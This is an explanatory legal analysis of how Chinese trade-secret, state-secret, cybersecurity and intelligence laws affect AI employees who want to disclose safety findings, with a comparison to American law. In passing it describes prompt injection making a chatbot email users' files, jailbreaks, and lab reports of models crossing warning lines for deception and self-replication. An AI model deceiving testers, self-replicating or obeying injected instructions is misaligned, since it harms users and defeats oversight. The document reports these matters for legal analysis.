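| Unpublished dangerous-capability result | Lawful, and often part of the job | Trade-secret rules exempt lawful reports in the public interest. Uncertain: which regulator would act, and whether the job is safe | Probable trade-secret violation: dismissal and a fine of 100,000 yuan or more. Uncertain for a bare warning without data | Up to five years in prison under Criminal Law Article 219-1, or more in serious cases. Uncertain: the result might also count as "intelligence" under Article 111 |
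| Security flaw in the company's product | Lawful; starts the company's two-day deadline | Lawful and officially encouraged | Prohibited before a fix unless the authorities agree; possible fine | Prohibited before publication. Uncertain: the rules set no clear penalty for a private message, but trade-secret law may apply |
| Finding from a classified project | Lawful if the manager is entitled to know the secret | Lawful only through secure channels to officials entitled to know. Uncertain: who they are | Up to seven years in prison under Article 398 if the circumstances are serious | Usually up to five years under Article 111 for one item at the lowest secrecy level, and longer for higher levels |

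#### A released model

Suppose the chatbot tells users with chest pain to wait until morning. Anyone with an account can see this advice, so the company would struggle to call it a secret. It could more easily call the cause a secret, such as a mistake in the training data, because only insiders know it. A researcher who posts screenshots from the public app is therefore much safer than one who posts the internal test logs that explain the advice. The company may still have a rule against staff commenting publicly on its products, and could dismiss the researcher for breaking it.

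A "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, is harder to classify. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes a chatbot email a user's files to a stranger, that is an ordinary security flaw, and the vulnerability rules very probably apply. Their application is less clear when a prompt only gets the model to write something it should refuse, because nobody has broken into a system. The rules do not mention AI models. But the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, requires providers to deal with "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in their products, and a regulator could count most jailbreaks as "other risks". A researcher who wants to publish one would be safer waiting for a fix.

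#### A security flaw

If the Hangzhou researcher finds a flaw in a free software library that a foreign group maintains, the researcher can tell that group, as Chen did, because it provides the product. The researcher should tell the employer at the same time, so that the company does not repeat Alibaba's mistake. A foreign AI safety institute with no role in the library does not qualify for the exception, even if it could warn many more people.

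Under Article 65 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, publishing a flaw in violation of the rules can bring a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 1 million yuan, and if a company is at fault, the employees directly responsible can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

#### A classified project

Suppose the drone engineer finds that the software mistakes ambulances for army trucks at dusk. A report on how the error rate changes with distance may well reveal the customer's classified requirements, which would make the report a state secret too. A general remark that image models confuse similar vehicles in poor light reveals nothing about the contract.

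The State Secrets Law makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. The engineer can raise the problem with the project's managers and the company's secrecy office and, through them, the military customer. All of them may prefer to keep the finding quiet, but the customer at least has a reason to care whether the software works.

### Trade secrets

For most AI staff, trade-secret law is a more immediate obstacle to disclosure than the national security laws, because it covers material that no official has classified. New trade-secret rules from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 June 2026. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) notes that many commentators wrongly call them "regulations", a term for higher-ranking texts. Fines for violations come from a statute, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

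Under Article 5 of the rules, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), information is a trade secret only if it is not publicly known, it has commercial value, and its owner has taken measures to keep it confidential. The article lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the kinds of information that can qualify.

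A dangerous-capability result easily meets the first condition if the company has not published it. It usually meets the third, because a confidentiality agreement or restricted access to the test system is enough. Its commercial value is less certain. Article 7 includes information that shortens research or improves a product's reputation, and even data from failed experiments can have value. A full set of test questions, scores and model answers would save a competitor work, so it probably qualifies. Knowing only that a model failed a test on pathogens is less useful to a competitor. The company could argue that keeping the failure secret protects the product's reputation, but it is unclear whether a regulator would count that as commercial value.

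Under Article 15, which contains the most important exception for a worried employee, people generally do not infringe a trade secret when they lawfully disclose it to state bodies because they need to expose illegal acts, safeguard national security or protect the public interest. A report to the Cyberspace Administration about a model that helps people make weapons fits this exception well. The exception does not cover a post on social media, however serious the danger, because it applies only to disclosure to state organs, statutory bodies with administrative functions, and their staff.

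Under Article 10, an employee who collects evidence by sending trade secrets to a personal email account or cloud drive without authorisation has obtained them improperly, even before disclosing anything. Article 15 protects disclosure to the regulator but does not mention copying. An employee would be safer describing the test to the regulator and saying which company system holds the results.

The rules apply to employees as well as businesses, because Article 14 extends them to any person. It also covers third parties, which could include a Chinese journalist, who publish a secret when they know or should know that the source obtained or disclosed it unlawfully. The fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan, rising to 5 million in serious cases, and a case can be treated as serious if it endangers national or public interests. Lu (2026) writes in *China strengthens trade secret protections* that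 the rules also lower the evidence needed for enforcement. Under Article 20, officials may find an infringement if the disclosed information is substantially the same as the company's secret and the employee had access to it, unless there is evidence that the employee got it lawfully.

Moving abroad does not necessarily protect a former employee. Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* (2026) reports that the rules cover infringements outside China that harm Chinese businesses, and that the regulator's June 2026 campaign on trade secrets named AI as a key industry. Someone in London would be hard to fine, but they might have property or family in China.

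#### Supplying trade secrets to foreigners

The criminal law is stricter when the recipient of trade secrets is foreign. The ordinary offence of infringing trade secrets, in Article 219 of the Criminal Law, applies only if the circumstances are serious. Article 219-1, in force since March 2021, has no such threshold. It punishes anyone who steals, obtains by spying, buys or illegally provides trade secrets for an organisation or person outside China. The sentence is up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. In serious cases, it is at least five years in prison and a fine.

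The recipient can be a university laboratory, a safety institute or a newspaper, as well as a competitor or a foreign government. The article also does not require payment, so good motives would probably affect the sentence more than the verdict. An employee could argue that a disclosure to prevent serious harm was not "illegal", but the 2026 rules give that argument little support because their exception for public-interest reports covers only reports to Chinese state bodies.

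An employee who sends an unpublished capability result to a foreign researcher could go to prison, even if the result has no connection with national security. This is a serious problem for international AI safety work, which depends partly on researchers comparing unpublished results. The practical solution is for the company to approve the exchange, since the owner of a trade secret can share it, but data export and state secrets rules still apply.

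### Li Wenliang and public-order powers

The authorities can also silence a warning that contains no secret. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a chat group of fellow doctors that there were seven cases of SARS linked to a local seafood market. Police summoned him on 3 January 2020, according to Taiwan News. They reprimanded him and had him sign a statement promising to commit no more "law-breaking actions", Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reports. The reprimand included a threat of arrest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*. Li died of Covid-19 on 7 February.

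Police accused Li of spreading rumours, not of leaking anything. China's law on public-order offences allows up to ten days' detention for deliberately disturbing public order by spreading rumours. Article 13 of the Cybersecurity Law prohibits using networks to spread false information that disrupts economic or social order, and the police make the initial decision about whether a statement is false.

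Li's message correctly warned of danger but called the disease SARS, when it was a new relative of SARS. AI researchers can easily make a similar mistake. If a test shows that a model helps with two steps in making a pathogen and the researcher writes that it "can build a bioweapon", an official can object that the claim is inaccurate. A precise description of the test is harder to attack but is also likely to reveal more of the company's trade secrets.

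The National Supervisory Commission, the state's top anti-corruption agency, investigated after Li's death caused public anger. It reported on 19 March that the reprimand was improper and the police procedure irregular. According to China Daily, it also concluded that Li had contributed positively to controlling the epidemic. Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised within hours, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020). A deputy police chief received a demerit, and the officer who reprimanded Li an admonition.

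This shows that the authorities can admit they were wrong to silence someone. But China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) criticises the findings for calling the police action improper without examining it further, even though it was the central question. The correction also came after a pandemic had proved Li right and while much of the country was mourning. An AI engineer who warns about a disaster that has not happened cannot expect the same attention.

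### Lawful channels

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, gives the broadest right to report. Article 15 lets anyone tell the internet regulator, the police or other relevant departments about acts that endanger cybersecurity. The department must handle the report promptly or pass it to one that can. It must also keep the person's details secret and protect their lawful rights. Article 47 requires officials to protect any trade secrets they learn through their work.

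Article 15 clearly covers a report about leaked user data, but it may not cover a report that a model deceives its testers, because nobody has necessarily endangered a network. The 2025 amendments added Article 20, which commits the state to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision for AI but gives employees no right to report AI risks. For a released chatbot, the 2023 generative AI rules may be more useful, since they let users complain about services that break the law, and an employee with an ordinary account is also a user.

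#### Incident reports

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or its data and affects the state, society or the economy, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). A software defect can be the cause. An ordinary company must report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, while an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report to the police and the body that protects that infrastructure.

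Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025) lists the thresholds for reporting an incident. They include a leak of personal information on more than 1 million people, direct losses above 5 million yuan, and any other incident that seriously threatens national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. If the Hangzhou chatbot exposed 2 million users' details, the company would have to report the leak. A test result about an unreleased model would normally fall outside the rules, because no harm has occurred.

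Article 6 encourages individuals to report serious incidents too. They can use a telephone hotline (12387), a website, WeChat, email or fax. If a company tries to hide an incident, its outside service providers may report it. This could help a contractor who tests models for the company. The company has a reason to listen to staff who want to report, because the authorities can reduce or waive its liability if it took reasonable precautions, limited the harm and reported in time.

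#### Rewards and protection for insiders

Insiders can expose a dangerous product through official channels and get the authorities to act. In 2018 a veteran worker at a vaccine maker tipped off the authorities, and inspectors then found that the company had fabricated production records for 110,000 doses of rabies vaccine, according to Caixin Global's *China Mulls Whistleblower System for Food and Drug Safety* (2019). Caixin also reports that in September 2019 the State Council issued a policy on government supervision of business that called for a system to reward and strictly protect insiders who expose serious violations and major risks.

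The policy is guidance to government departments, and its practical effect depends on later rules. Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors* links the policy to reward measures that the market regulator and the finance ministry issued in 2021. According to DLA Piper (2022), people who provide the best evidence of a major violation can receive 5% of the resulting fines and confiscated money, or 5,000 yuan if that is more. The regulator must keep their reports strictly confidential. These measures reward reports of legal violations, so a researcher would have to identify a law that the company had broken, and there may be no such law for a new kind of AI risk.

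China has no general AI law, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes, and no protection written specifically for AI staff who report safety problems. Workplace safety law gives clearer protection to workers who report problems with production safety. It prohibits employers from dismissing them or cutting their pay for doing so, and a 2020 draft guideline promised inside informants "ample rewards" because they risk retaliation, according to China Daily.

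Confidentiality also protects a person who reports a problem less when few people know about it. If only three researchers ran the test that revealed the problem, the company can probably guess who reported it even if the regulator never gives a name.

#### Where vulnerability reports go

Reporting a security flaw to the government raises a different problem for some engineers. Cary and Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares these reports with the police and with China's national computer emergency centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military. Cary and Del Rosso worry that these bodies can use a flaw for hacking before the maker fixes it.

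The Log4j case is not evidence for or against that worry, because Alibaba told the ministry only after the flaw was public. An engineer who objects to helping state hackers can at least report a flaw to the product's maker first, and immediately, so that the maker can start on a fix before the company's two-day deadline runs out.

### What Chinese laboratories publish

Despite these restraints, Chinese laboratories publish research on dangerous behaviour in AI models, including their own. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, began publishing risk reports in July 2025. The first, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and a model's ability to copy itself. It used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable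 risk.

No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. It published these results publicly in English, although an individual employee could not safely send dangerous-capability results of this kind abroad.

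DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, is a closer example for a private company. The peer-reviewed version added a safety evaluation to the company's January paper. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that an external filter improved safety. It also warned that people could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more practical.

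These publications differ from a leak mainly in who authorised them. DeepSeek owned its results and could choose to make them public, and its staff could then discuss the published findings with foreign colleagues without disclosing a trade secret. The publications are also evidence that Chinese law does not treat every finding about a dangerous model as a national security matter. They are weaker evidence about what happens to the worst results, because institutions choose what to release, and outsiders cannot tell what they held back or whether their reasons were legal or commercial.

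The chatbot researcher can probably make the best use of the DeepSeek paper inside the company, by showing it to a manager who fears that publishing a bad test result is illegal or would ruin the business. The paper is evidence that a leading competitor published such results in a foreign journal. If the manager still refuses to publish, the researcher can take the result to a regulator, but has no comparable right to submit it to *Nature*.

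## How foreign analysts overstate and understate these laws

Foreign analysts often draw opposite conclusions from the same few articles of these laws. Some treat every Chinese employee as a potential spy, while others treat the duty to assist as an empty phrase. Either view could mislead an engineer deciding whether to refuse a request, or a foreign researcher deciding whether to work with that engineer. The longest argument has been over whether Chinese officials could make Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, spy on customers abroad.

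### The legal opinion for Huawei

In May 2018 Huawei gave the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a 37-page opinion by Zhong Lun, the Chinese law firm that also wrote the guide to the Counter-Espionage Law. The FCC was considering a rule to stop telecoms companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers that it considered a security risk. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets four claims from the opinion beside other lawyers' replies:

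- No law lets the authorities demand a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into a network.
- Chinese law protects the legitimate interests of businesses against intelligence officers.
- The National Intelligence Law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.
- The laws on counter-terrorism and counter-espionage allow demands only for clear and specific purposes.

The claim about backdoors describes the texts accurately, since none of them mentions backdoors. But Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law lets intelligence bodies ask for "necessary" help without listing the kinds of help, so the lack of a specific power does not show that officials have no power. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the question of how Huawei has to cooperate.

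Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities", which would breach the constitution's protection of privacy. This reply is weak because Article 40, which protects the privacy of correspondence, makes an exception for state security and criminal investigations, the situations in which officers would make a demand. No independent body enforces the promise to protect legitimate interests, and the same is true of Article 8 of the intelligence law. The claim about clear and specific purposes was doubtful in 2018, and the wider definition of espionage in the 2023 law has weakened it further.

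The lawyers who wrote the opinion also had little freedom to conclude anything else. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that one of them, Chen Jihong, is a Party member, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. This does not make the opinion wrong, but readers should judge it by its arguments and give little weight to a large Chinese firm's signature.

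Huawei then asked Clifford Chance, a London law firm, to review the opinion. Clifford Chance told Yang that it "is not authorised to advise on PRC law", though it thought Zhong Lun's analysis was sound. According to Sinopsis, the review contains a similar disclaimer.

Huawei dropped these qualifications when it spoke to the public. In February 2019 it cited Clifford Chance for the claim that a company would face no sanctions for refusing to install a backdoor, according to The Register (2019). That June its cybersecurity chief, John Suffolk, told British MPs that no Chinese law obliged Huawei to work with the government "with anything whatsoever", as South China Morning Post's *Huawei not bound by Chinese spy laws* reports. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, had already contradicted this in March, saying that organisations and citizens had to assist national intelligence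 work, although China asked companies to obey local laws abroad.

According to Computer Weekly, Suffolk also said the Chinese government had made clear that the law did not require this of any company. But officials' assurances do not change the law, and later officials can ignore them.

### Donald Clarke's critique

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, published a reply of more than ten pages in March 2019. According to a blog post, *Huawei* (2019), he objected that the opinion did not address what provincial and local governments might demand, and argued that the state can pressure a company in many ways besides prosecution. Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, reports that Clarke also said Chinese courts are "an arm of the state" and do not act as a check on it.

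A rebuttal commissioned by Huawei cited China's Administrative Procedure Law, which lets companies sue government bodies, and a public directory with millions of cases in which firms had asked for relief from official acts. Chinese companies clearly can sue the government, but the rebuttal would be much stronger if one of those cases had stopped an intelligence demand. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a demand, other than by leaving China.

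A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path". This is slightly overstated, because a company can sue over a penalty under the Counter-Espionage Law, but it is nearly true of the demand itself. Under a 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, administrative lawsuits cannot challenge anything that the police or state security organs do under express powers in the Criminal Procedure Law. Officers can therefore avoid an administrative lawsuit by treating the matter as a criminal investigation.

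The Federal Communications Commission rejected the argument about courts when it designated Huawei a security threat. Its order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020) quotes Zhou Qiang, then head of the Supreme People's Court, telling judges to resist the "western" idea of judicial independence. The order also notes that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law conceded that their opinion did not take political realities into account.

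Clarke has the better argument about what would happen if officials insisted. But a company's inability to refuse does not show that anyone has asked it to spy. Hawes (2022), in *Huawei*, finds the espionage allegations against the company "vague and poorly substantiated", but accepts that banning its equipment from 5G networks may be prudent. A government can reasonably avoid a supplier that could not refuse an order, even without evidence that the supplier has ever received one.

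### The law's reach outside China

Zhong Lun's claim about overseas subsidiaries drew a detailed answer from a Swedish law firm. Mannheimer Swartling's *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019) finds three ways in which the law could affect a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary:

- The law might apply to the subsidiary directly, because Article 7 covers "organisations" and sets no geographical limit.
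- The subsidiary's Chinese employees might have a duty to assist because of their citizenship.
- The parent company in China could instruct the subsidiary to cooperate, or replace its managers with people who would.

The firm concludes that, within a foreign-owned group, the law covers only the companies in China. Microsoft's Beijing subsidiary would have to comply, but Microsoft itself would not.

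The firm's lawyers cautioned that they had read an English translation of the law literally and in the light of public international law, and had not interpreted it as a Chinese court or ministry would. They also did not address what kind of help the law requires. Most of their conclusions about foreign subsidiaries use words such as "could" and "conceivable".

The argument based on the parent company's control is the strongest of the three. As Clarke argues, the parent must obey the authorities, and a wholly owned subsidiary must obey the parent. This argument does not depend on Chinese law applying abroad, so Zhong Lun's point about territorial jurisdiction does not answer it. The argument that Article 7 applies abroad because it states no geographic limit is much weaker. Mannheimer Swartling points out that the Cybersecurity Law does state its territorial limits, but legislators often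 leave such limits unstated without intending a law to apply worldwide.

Later writers have tended to drop the caveats. Carlsson, who links to the Swedish report, says without qualification that the intelligence law is extraterritorial and covers Chinese citizens living abroad. A Canadian MP told a parliamentary hearing that it compels "all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad" to collaborate on request, according to openparliament.ca. These statements may be right, but they do not independently confirm what the original lawyers offered as one possible interpretation.

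Who runs the foreign office matters a great deal to an employee. If an engineer moves from the Hangzhou company to its subsidiary in Singapore, an intelligence officer could ask the managers in Hangzhou for Singaporean customers' chat logs, and the managers could order the engineer to send them. The engineer would have to choose between obeying the employer and obeying Singapore's data protection law. If the engineer joined an unrelated Singaporean company instead, officers would have to approach the engineer personally and could not detain anyone in Singapore for refusing.

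Changing nationality does not necessarily end the pressure from these laws. Carlsson argues that family or property in China can matter more than citizenship, and the Chinese authorities may not accept the change. For example, they claim that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, has resumed Chinese citizenship.

### Claims that overstate the duties

The Cipher Brief column that describes Article 7 as an order to steal foreign secrets ends by calling it the "only prudent response" to treat all Chinese citizens and companies as "potential intelligence collectors". This does not follow from Article 7. A general duty to help when asked does not show whom the agencies have asked. A foreign laboratory that followed the advice would exclude very many people who have never met an intelligence officer.

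*The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law*, an article in The Diplomat, exaggerates in a different way. It concludes that the law obliges citizens "to spy on one another" and presents this as an admission by the legal scholar Gu Bin. Gu had written only that citizens must support intelligence work, and that the work must be defensive. Article 16 of the Counter-Espionage Law would have been better evidence because it requires people to report espionage they discover, though even it does not require them to watch their neighbours.

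US officials have made the argument both carefully and carelessly. The FCC's order states in one paragraph that the intelligence law "compels" Huawei to assist in espionage, and in the next that the law is "broad enough to allow" the government to compel this, which is much easier to defend. The order also cites Article 11 for the power to work outside China, which is in Article 10. The US government's telecoms policy agency wrote that Chinese laws oblige Huawei to cooperate with "any request" from the Chinese government to use the company's systems (NTIA 2020). That wording leaves out Article 14's limits on who can ask and for what.

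#### Refusal as a crime

According to the Cipher Brief column, Huawei and TikTok "would be in violation of China's law" if they refused to cooperate with the intelligence services. That is broadly right if the request is lawful and the help is necessary. But a refusal is a crime only in narrow circumstances, such as when it obstructs state security officers and has serious consequences, or in certain wartime cases.

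#### The US counterintelligence bulletin

In June 2023 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, published *Safeguarding Our Future*, a two-page warning to American companies about eight Chinese laws. The document is cautiously worded. It warns that the laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms to assist intelligence work, and tells readers not to rely on it for legal analysis.

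However, its account of the 2021 rules on software flaws is wrong. According to the bulletin, nobody may disclose a flaw publicly or share it overseas until the Chinese authorities have completed an assessment. This leaves out the exception for sharing a flaw with the product's provider, which covered Chen Zhaojun's email to Apache. An engineer who believed the bulletin might hold back a lawful and urgent warning.

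#### Company information as a state secret

The bulletin also warns that "any documents, data, materials, or items" could count as relevant to national security under the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law. The law prohibits stealing, buying or illegally providing such material, as Faegre Drinker's *China Enacts Updated Counterespionage Law* notes, and a foreign party must be involved. Carlsson goes further than the bulletin and overstates the prohibition, writing that the law bars the transfer of all information related to national security and protects it in the same way as state secrets.

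Most of an AI company's internal documents are unclassified, so it is wrong to call them all state secrets. Analysts who do often still give sensible advice, because sending an unclassified document abroad can be illegal too.

#### The case against TikTok

The US government's case against TikTok depended on what Chinese officials might do in future. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The government argued that Beijing could use its power over ByteDance to get data on about 170 million American users. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The court accepted that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work and gives Beijing power over private data the company holds. A reasonable prediction was enough for the court, which did not require proof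 that China had already obtained the data.

The court was right about the general duty. Its description of the data powers is too broad if it means that officials have permanent access to everything, since Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers data needed for national security or a criminal case and requires approval. That distinction does not affect the judgment, which depended on whether officials could get the data if they wanted it. A parent company in Beijing would find it very hard to stop them. The judgment is much less useful for predicting what would happen to an individual ByteDance engineer who refused to run the search.

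### Claims that understate the duties

Huawei's statement that a company would face no sanctions for refusing was doubtful even in February 2019. Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, allowed fines of up to 500,000 yuan for network operators that refused to give the police or state security organs technical support. Huawei could have replied that it does not operate its customers' networks and that a backdoor is not ordinary technical support. This defense is weaker for a chatbot company than for an equipment maker, because a chatbot company runs its own service.

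Some analysts correctly note that the National Intelligence Law sets no penalty for refusing to assist, but they often assume that officers will use that law alone. An officer whose Article 14 request fails can reframe it as a data demand or a counter-espionage inspection, and refusing either one carries penalties.

The phrase "in accordance with law" is also a weak defence, because it helps only against improper requests. An engineer cannot use it to refuse a proper request on moral grounds.

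### Comparison with American law

A more general defence of the Chinese laws is that Western governments do the same. The comparison has some basis. American agencies can make companies hand over data in secret, and Hawes argues that the US and its closest intelligence allies have deliberately prevented full encryption of network data to protect their own access. The differences are mostly in what a company or person can do after receiving the demand:

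| Power | Court's role beforehand | Right to contest | Freedom to protest publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign-intelligence directive (Section 702, as renewed in 2024) | A special court approves the programme's rules, but not each target | The company can petition that court and appeal | It must keep the directive secret but can criticise the law |
| US national security letter, an FBI demand for customer records | None | The recipient can ask a federal court to cancel the demand or the gag | The FBI usually imposes a gag; the recipient can criticise the law |
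| US secrecy order on a patent application | None | Appeal to the commerce secretary; claim for compensation | The inventor must keep the invention secret but can criticise the system |
| US Defense Production Act order | None | The company can sue | No general gag |
| Chinese request under Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law | None | Complaint to the authorities; no stated way to suspend the request or sue | Everyone must protect intelligence work secrets |
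| Chinese data demand under Article 35 of the Data Security Law | None | Complaint to the authorities | No express gag in the article, but secrecy laws may apply |

Three of the four American powers need no judge's approval before a demand, so the two countries differ less on this point than Americans might assume. They differ much more on the right to contest a demand. Tanner contrasts the 2017 intelligence law, which provides no procedure for suing, with the many American lawsuits over national security letters and their confidentiality clauses.

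The cases of Yahoo and Microsoft show that companies can contest government demands for data more easily in the United States than in China, but may still have to comply. In China, Yahoo gave the authorities information about the emails of the journalist Shi Tao, whom a court sentenced to ten years in prison in 2005. In the United States, Yahoo refused to obey surveillance directives in 2007 and challenged them in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost, and the public did not learn most of the details until 2014. Microsoft won an appeal in a criminal case in 2016 over emails stored in Dublin, but Congress then passed a law that requires American companies to produce such data.

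Public protest can make a difference too. In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. Davida and his university objected publicly, and the government withdrew the order later that year. A Chinese engineer who complained to a newspaper about a classification decision could be accused of revealing the secret, and the newspaper probably wouldn't print the complaint.

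The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest American counterpart to China's peacetime mobilisation duties. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Deliberate violations carry up to a year in prison. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. The power to compel contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use this power to make an engineer write the software it has ordered from a company.

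In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused publicly, the Pentagon then declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. An American company can evidently be punished severely for refusing military terms, but Anthropic could explain its refusal to the public and ask a judge to intervene, neither of which any Chinese AI company is known to have done.

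The most likely consequence of refusing is losing the job, and a Chinese engineer may have more legal protection against that than an American one. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A Chinese employer has to prove a lawful ground if the employee goes to arbitration.

### Power relations and arguments from statutes

Carlsson argues that Chinese people find it hard to refuse state requests because of power relations and custom. If so, the 2017 law neither created the pressure nor set its limits, which challenges both sides of the Huawei dispute. The Shi Tao case supports this argument, since Yahoo provided the information more than a decade before Article 7 existed. Sinopsis made a similar argument in 2019 and added that foreign governments quote Article 7 so often because pointing to a published law is easier than explaining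 the Chinese political system or revealing classified evidence. Readers can then easily mistake the law for the cause of the problem.

The Cipher Brief column suggests that Beijing could reduce foreign suspicion by repealing the 2017 law. If Carlsson is right, repeal would change little for an employee whom state security officers want to recruit. Huawei's argument also fails, because officers who can threaten a company's licences or an employee's family do not need a penalty clause. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) concludes that the Party follows its laws when they produce the results it wants and quickly departs from them when they get in its way.

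However, Carlsson's brief offers no interviews or documented refusals as evidence about custom. The claim that the law made no practical difference is more convincing for the National Intelligence Law than for the laws that followed it. The Data Security Law set a specific fine for withholding data from the police, and the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law let officers punish people whose cases were too weak to prosecute. These changes give officials options they would otherwise have to improvise.

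The state's power over companies also varies from case to case. For years, Alibaba and Tencent withheld loan data from a scheme that the central bank supported, so the state does not always get its way. To predict how a company would respond to a demand, an analyst would need to know which state body was making it, how badly that body wanted the help, and what it could do to the company. Former employees and company lawyers are probably better sources on those questions than the text of Article 7.
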